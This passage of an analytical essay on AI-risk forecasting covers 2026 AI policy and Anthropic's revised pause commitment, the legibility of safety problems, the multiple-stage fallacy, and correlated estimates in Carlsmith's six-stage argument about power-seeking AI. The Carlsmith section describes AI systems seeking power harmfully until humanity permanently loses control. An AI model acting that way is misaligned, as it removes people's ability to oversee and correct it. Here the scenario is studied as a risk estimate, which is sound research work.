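Institutions that look incompetent now may do better once the danger is visible. Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support this. In a post about its new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as the start of requirements that developers of the most advanced models create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. But New York's law takes effect only in January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026), and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

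The US federal government has preferred voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a presidential order in June that set up voluntary government review of advanced models before their release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord. They promised to:

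- monitor their models during training and deployment;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
- hire outside auditors;
- have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and the president called it "morally binding". However, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

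Federal policy could still become stricter or looser. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. But the White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to the AGORA database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In July, the entry listed the framework as not yet enacted.

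It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to visible danger. Baker Botts links a Federal Trade Commission investigation of leading AI companies to a wave of breaches that included the Hugging Face attack. But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack.

Most of these measures concern disclosure and auditing, so they are more likely to make developers more competent than to give researchers more time. Even that effect may be small, because a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The extra time gained in 2026 came mainly from companies' own short pauses.

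The danger may also stay ambiguous until it is too late to respond. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a set capability level would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the level. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. More thorough laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

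### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's old policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the change did not lower any existing protection. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained the decision by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

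Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This situation resembles Yudkowsky's bad Nash equilibrium. It also illustrates what *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of his book, calls the Free Energy Fallacy, the belief that someone can win just by doing better on the one thing they care about. A company that is safer than its rivals still needs money, computer chips and customers.

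Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy was a way for the company to bind itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers also see a broken promise, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. That last view would also count against the White House accord, which has no more legal force than Anthropic's pledge had.

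The new policy still commits Anthropic to delays, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model to contain catastrophic risk until it loses that lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. In other cases it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Such commitments make companies' behaviour more correlated, much as sharing a contractor did. This helps if one careless company is enough to cause a disaster, but does harm if one careful company would be enough to prevent one.

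### Visible and hidden problems

Progress on one subproblem can reduce the chance of solving another. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may well deploy it while an illegible one remains. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

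Suppose a dangerously capable system will be ready in four years, and a hidden problem has a 55% chance of being solved within four years and an 80% chance within eight, as on the curve in the research time section. Researchers will solve the visible problem in eight years, or in four with more funding. If leaders wait for the visible problem to be solved, the extra funding moves deployment from year eight to year four and lowers the chance that both problems are solved by then from 80% to 55%. If leaders deploy after four years regardless, the funding raises that chance from zero to 55%. The funding is therefore harmful only if the chance that leaders would wait is above about 69%.

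Several commenters doubt that they would. One recalls that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused the "MechaHitler" scandal. Another thinks that people with the right incentives can ignore even obvious problems. The training pauses of 2026 are evidence to the contrary, since companies did briefly stop some work over failures they could see.

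Dai also discusses Christiano's counterargument that solving a visible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a hidden one. Work on aligning current models, for example, may build the knowledge and skills needed to align much more capable ones. Dai questions how strong this dependence is and asks whether some less visible problems would still be better to work on. Another commenter worries that such work often makes the hidden problems worse, and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example.

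Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. But this may be hard. Dai's follow-up list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the philosophical competence that AI systems would need to help with safety research. Dai feels somewhat hopeless about making all these problems clear to the people who matter.

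The effect Dai describes should be strongest when civilizational adequacy is middling. A very inadequate civilization would deploy the system whether or not anyone had solved the visible problems, so solving them would not bring deployment forward. A highly adequate one would also look for hidden problems and wait to deploy until those were solved.

### Whether incompetence also slows AI down

A civilization too incompetent to align advanced AI might also be too incompetent to build it soon, or at all. Suppose a competent civilization and an incompetent one are equally likely. The competent one builds advanced AI 90% of the time and fails to align it in 20% of those cases. The incompetent one builds it 50% of the time and fails to align it in 90% of those cases. The chance that someone builds misaligned AI is then

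0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.315

Multiplying the average chance of building the AI (70%) by the average chance of failing to align it (55%) gives 38.5%. The correlation lowers the risk in this case because people who are less competent at alignment are also less likely to build the AI.

This protection depends on whether building AI takes the same kind of competence as aligning it. Adequacy is relative to a goal, so a society can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Investors and customers pay for more capable models, so many people work on improving them. There is much less money in finding flaws that nobody can see yet. If the incompetent civilization in the example also builds advanced AI 90% of the time, the risk rises from 31.5% to 49.5%.

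## Estimating a joint probability when outcomes are correlated

Forecasters usually estimate a joint probability by splitting the question into stages and multiplying the stages' probabilities. Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, and people often don't adjust their estimates enough to reflect this.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable. Someone lists the stages that lead to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. He blamed three habits. People don't raise the probability of later stages enough when they assume that the earlier ones have succeeded. They avoid probabilities close to 100%, even when these are justified. And they treat a stage as required when the outcome could be reached without it.

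His example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. In an extract printed in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that he had given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of the six remaining stages of the contest, which gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

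His victory doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because improbable things sometimes happen. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) gives a better argument against it. Every candidate had to get attention, withstand scrutiny, do well in the early states and collect delegates, so the same reasoning would give each of the 17 original candidates about a 1.6% chance. Those chances add up to only 27%, which would leave a 73% chance that none of them won. For the chances to add up to 100%, a typical candidate would need about a 62% chance of passing each stage.

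The stages were also connected, because a candidate who survives one has probably shown strengths that help with the next, and winning brings momentum. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out that by the last stage, party leaders who might try to block Trump had far less than a 50% chance of succeeding. Not every stage was essential either, since Trump lost the first contest, in Iowa, and still won the nomination.

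Silver later wrote that 10% or 15% would have been a reasonable estimate (quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky*, 2016). Six stages give that result if each has a chance of 68% to 73%. An error of about 20 percentage points per stage was therefore enough to make the forecast too low by a factor of six to ten.

The same mistake is harder to notice when the improbable event doesn't happen, as when Trump lost the 2020 election. According to the Washington Examiner's *Election experts say Trump is 99.5% likely to lose*, two pollsters multiplied his chances in separate states and gave him a 0.5% chance of re-election. Multiplying a 47% chance in each of seven states would produce that figure. But polls can be wrong in the same direction everywhere, and if the seven states always went the same way, his chance of winning them all would be 47%.

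### Why multiplying can still be correct

The name of the fallacy has led some people to distrust any product of probabilities. But the chain rule is always valid:

p(A and B and C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B)

The error is in the numbers people put into the formula. To estimate the last term, a forecaster has to imagine that A and B have already happened and ask what else would probably be true.

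How an earlier success should change the forecast for a later problem depends on how the success came about. Suppose an AI company has dealt with three problems. If it prevented all three before they caused trouble, it will probably prevent a fourth. If it noticed each one only after it had appeared, that is a reason to expect it to miss the fourth too, and with a sufficiently capable system there may be no chance to fix a problem afterwards. A forecaster who counts both records as "three problems solved" will wrongly give both companies the same conditional probability of solving the fourth.

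Small errors in the conditional probabilities can greatly change the joint probability when the list is long. If each of 24 stages has a 95% chance of success given success in the earlier ones, the chance of completing them all is 29%. For the true chance to be 90%, each stage would need about 99.6%. The failure rate per stage is more than eleven times as high in the first case as in the second, even though both figures sound nearly certain.

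This example was originally a challenge to pessimists about alignment. A pessimist might say that two dozen things will change when AI systems become more capable than people, and that developers can't expect to handle all of them on the first attempt. Similar reasoning would have ruled out image generators, which have to get hands, birds, composition, colour and many other things right. Image generators exist because one training process taught them to do all of these things. The comparison shows that a long list of requirements doesn't have to mean a low probability of success, but alignment may differ because developers of image generators could keep correcting their failures.

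*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. The same calculation can produce both errors. If alignment could fail in 24 independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of failure is 71%, which is equivalent to a 29% chance of success.

A product of many probabilities isn't always too low, because a forecaster who is too low on one stage may be too high on another. One critic of a forecast about AI timelines argued that an estimate with six or more stages has at least a 90% chance of being a severe underestimate. He supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, and multiplied these to get 8%. But 8% is the chance of not underestimating any stage, and the overall estimate can avoid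 being too low even if some stages are.

### Correlated opinions about Carlsmith's stages

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. It multiplies the probabilities of six stages that lead to catastrophe by 2070:

1. People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
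3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

*Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, gives the result as roughly 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. Six equally likely stages would each need a probability of about 61% to give 5%. Disaster occurs if all the stages do, so positive correlation among them raises the risk rather than the chance of success.

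Carlsmith made each estimate conditional on the earlier stages, so the chain rule applies, but he and his reviewers may not have adjusted enough for those conditions. As evidence, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) correlates the reviewers' probabilities for each pair of stages. A positive correlation means that reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to give the other a high one too. The correlations use the logarithms of the odds, which treat the step from 90% to 99% as a large one. Positive correlations outnumbered negative ones.

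Two of the links have plausible explanations. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that power-seeking would lead to a complete takeover, perhaps because they expected AI to improve in sudden jumps. Those who expected strong incentives to build the systems also tended to expect dangerous use, perhaps because they thought society generally copes badly with powerful incentives.

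The statistical evidence is weak. The analysis left out one of about a dozen reviewers and had to fit Soares's differently organized answers to Carlsmith's stages. The number of positive correlations was significant in a simple test, but that test wrongly assumes the correlations are independent, when they all come from the same few people. The post includes a warning to put almost no trust in the result.

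Opinions about two outcomes can be strongly correlated even when the outcomes are independent. If an optimist gives each of two independent events a 20% chance and a pessimist gives each 80%, their opinions are perfectly correlated. Conversely, if every reviewer agreed exactly about how a common cause worked, there would be no differences of opinion to correlate, even though the outcomes could be strongly linked.

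The correlations are still useful to a forecaster who is unsure whom to believe. If the optimist and the pessimist are equally credible, averaging their estimates of 4% and 64% gives a 34% chance of both events, while multiplying the average estimates for each event gives 25%. Whether the higher figure is right depends on why they disagree. If they disagree about a fact that affects both events, such as whether AI will improve in sudden jumps, that fact is an uncertain common cause. If one of them is simply gloomier, the correlation is a shared error in the estimates.

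*Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that forecasters underestimate this effect because they can't easily adopt someone else's view of the world. A trader who loses money on bets against three unrelated companies should hesitate before making a fourth, even if the reasons for each bet were separate. The losses suggest that other people in the market know something the trader doesn't, though not what it is. Similarly, a forecaster who wrongly doubted the first three stages should move towards the views of people who expected all three, including their view of the fourth.

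The post supports this with a theorem about logical inductors, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve over time. If a simple procedure keeps producing statements that are consistent with the reasoner's axioms, the probability the reasoner gives the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%. But the theorem describes an endless series, so a forecaster can't use it to decide how much to adjust after three of six stages.

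### A forecast that mixed people's answers

In 2022 a health economist used Carlsmith's stages to argue that the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI was much lower than most people concerned about AI believed. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss this risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the chance of each stage on the way to such a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%.

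He thought this ignored how uncertain the answers were, and borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why people see no alien civilizations. For each stage, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, independently of its picks for the other stages. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and his headline average was 1.6%.

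The results are lopsided because a high probability can't make up for a low one when they are multiplied. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% doesn't raise that product.

Critics objected that the computer was mixing answers from people with incompatible views, producing combinations that might not match anyone's views. Suppose one person gives all six stages 10% and another gives them all 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each stage's answer is instead picked at random from the two people, the average total is only 2.6%, because most of the products combine low numbers from the first person with high numbers from the second.

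The economist had already acknowledged in his essay that correlated stages could invalidate the method, and he agreed that this was the strongest argument against it. He replied by publishing the correlations between the respondents' answers. There were more correlations than chance would produce, but he thought most of them involved the question of whether alignment is easy. He had also found that merging some of the stages did not change his main conclusion. A further comparison that keeps each respondent's answers together allows a more direct check.

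| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across people | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Mixing the answers reduced the ordinary average by 44%. The economist estimated that the effect could be about half, but didn't consider it fatal because everyone was already so uncertain.

The choice of average made a bigger difference. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds from n estimates and takes the nth root, so a few extremely low estimates can lower it sharply. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each stage, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

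The geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for a chance that depends on an unknown fact, though there are reasons to use it when combining forecasts from different people, and it has done well in some comparisons of forecasting methods. Suppose success requires two coins to land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each equally likely. The chance of success is either 1% or 49%, so it is 25% overall, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

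Using the ordinary average doesn't fix the method either. When the computer picks each stage's answer independently, the average of the products approaches the product of the average answers, which is 9.74% by direct calculation. This is the same result as assuming independence, because the sampling removed any connection between the stages. If the respondents' views are equally credible accounts of how the world might be, the best figure from the survey is 17.3%.

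The economist's broader point holds despite this criticism. An average risk can hide uncertainty about whether the world is fairly safe or very dangerous, and people would want to act differently in each case. He compared this to a house that a bad electrician might have wired. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to buy expensive insurance or replace the wiring.

### Estimating level by level

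A forecaster can keep the connections by making the shared factor explicit:

1. Name the factor, such as developer competence.
2. Divide it into a few levels and give each a probability.
3. Estimate each subproblem's chance of success at each level.
4. Multiply the chances within each level.
5. Average the products, weighting each by the probability of its level.

This estimate applies the earlier formula for averaging over a common cause. Each level of the common cause needs a description that someone could check without knowing whether alignment succeeded. For example, "outside reviewers can stop a release" could describe a good level of competence.

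Suppose competence has a 50% chance of being poor, 30% of being middling and 20% of being good, and that at any given level of competence, all five subproblems have the same chance of success.

| Level | Chance of the level | Each subproblem | All five at this level | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 20% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Middling | 30% | 60% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Good | 20% | 90% | 59% | 11.8% |

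The contributions add up to a joint probability of 14%. Each subproblem has an average success chance of 46%, and multiplying five of those chances together gives only 2%. The good level has a one-in-five chance of occurring but accounts for 83% of the total.

To get the same answer from the chain rule, a forecaster would have to give the five subproblems chances of 46%, 63%, 74%, 80% and 83%. Few people would arrive at those numbers by intuition. Someone who adjusted only halfway from 46% towards each correct figure would get a joint probability of 6%, less than half the right answer. Estimating how a competent developer would do is easier than working out how much to infer about competence from four earlier successes.

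A forecaster should spend most of the effort on estimating how likely the good level is and the success rate at that level, because these estimates affect the joint probability most. If the good level's success rate in the table were 80% instead of 90%, the joint probability would drop from 14% to 9%. If the poor level's rate were 40% instead of 20%, the joint probability would rise by only half a percentage point, although the product of the averages would rise from 2% to 5.5%.

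Using three levels is a simplification. If half of the cases in the good level had a success rate of 82% and the other half 98%, the joint probability would be 15%, so dividing that level further makes little difference here. Leaving out a second factor could matter more. A forecaster who included both research time and competence, which may be linked through civilizational adequacy, would need a probability for every combination of their levels. A subproblem that gets harder as the others get easier needs its own success rates at each level.

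### What the levels imply for choosing what to work on

The next table changes the chance of the good level and takes the difference from the poor level, leaving the middling level at 30%.

| Chance of the good level | Each subproblem, on average | Product of the averages | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 46% | 2.1% | 14% |
| 30% | 53% | 4.2% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 7.8% | 26% |

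Each ten percentage points moved from poor to good adds about six points to the joint probability. Moving ten points from poor to middling adds less than one, because even a middling developer rarely solves all five subproblems, while moving them from middling to good adds about five. Improving competence therefore helps little until developers reach the good level.

Suppose researchers instead find a solution to one subproblem that is certain to work at every level of competence. The joint probability rises from 14% to 17%, about half the gain from moving ten points of probability from poor to good. Someone who multiplied the averages would expect the solution to more than double the chance of overall success, from 2.1% to 4.5%. The proportional gain is only about a fifth because success mostly happens at the good level, where that subproblem already had a 90% chance of being solved.

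Working on the shared factor isn't always the best choice. Making a good developer ten percentage points more likely might take far more work than solving one subproblem. The comparison also reverses if one subproblem doesn't benefit from competence. For example, if detection has a 30% chance at every level of competence and the other four subproblems keep their earlier rates, the joint probability is 5%. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from a poor developer to a good one raises it to 7%, but a certain solution to detection raises it to 17%. The most valuable subproblem to work on is therefore the one most likely to remain unsolved when everything else goes well, which may not be the one with the lowest average chance of being solved.

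Finding out which level applies can also change the choice. At the poor level, guaranteeing a solution to one subproblem raises the chance of solving all five from 0.03% to only 0.16%, so almost nothing helps except greater competence. At the middling level, the same guarantee raises the chance from 8% to 13%, and at the good level from 59% to 66%.
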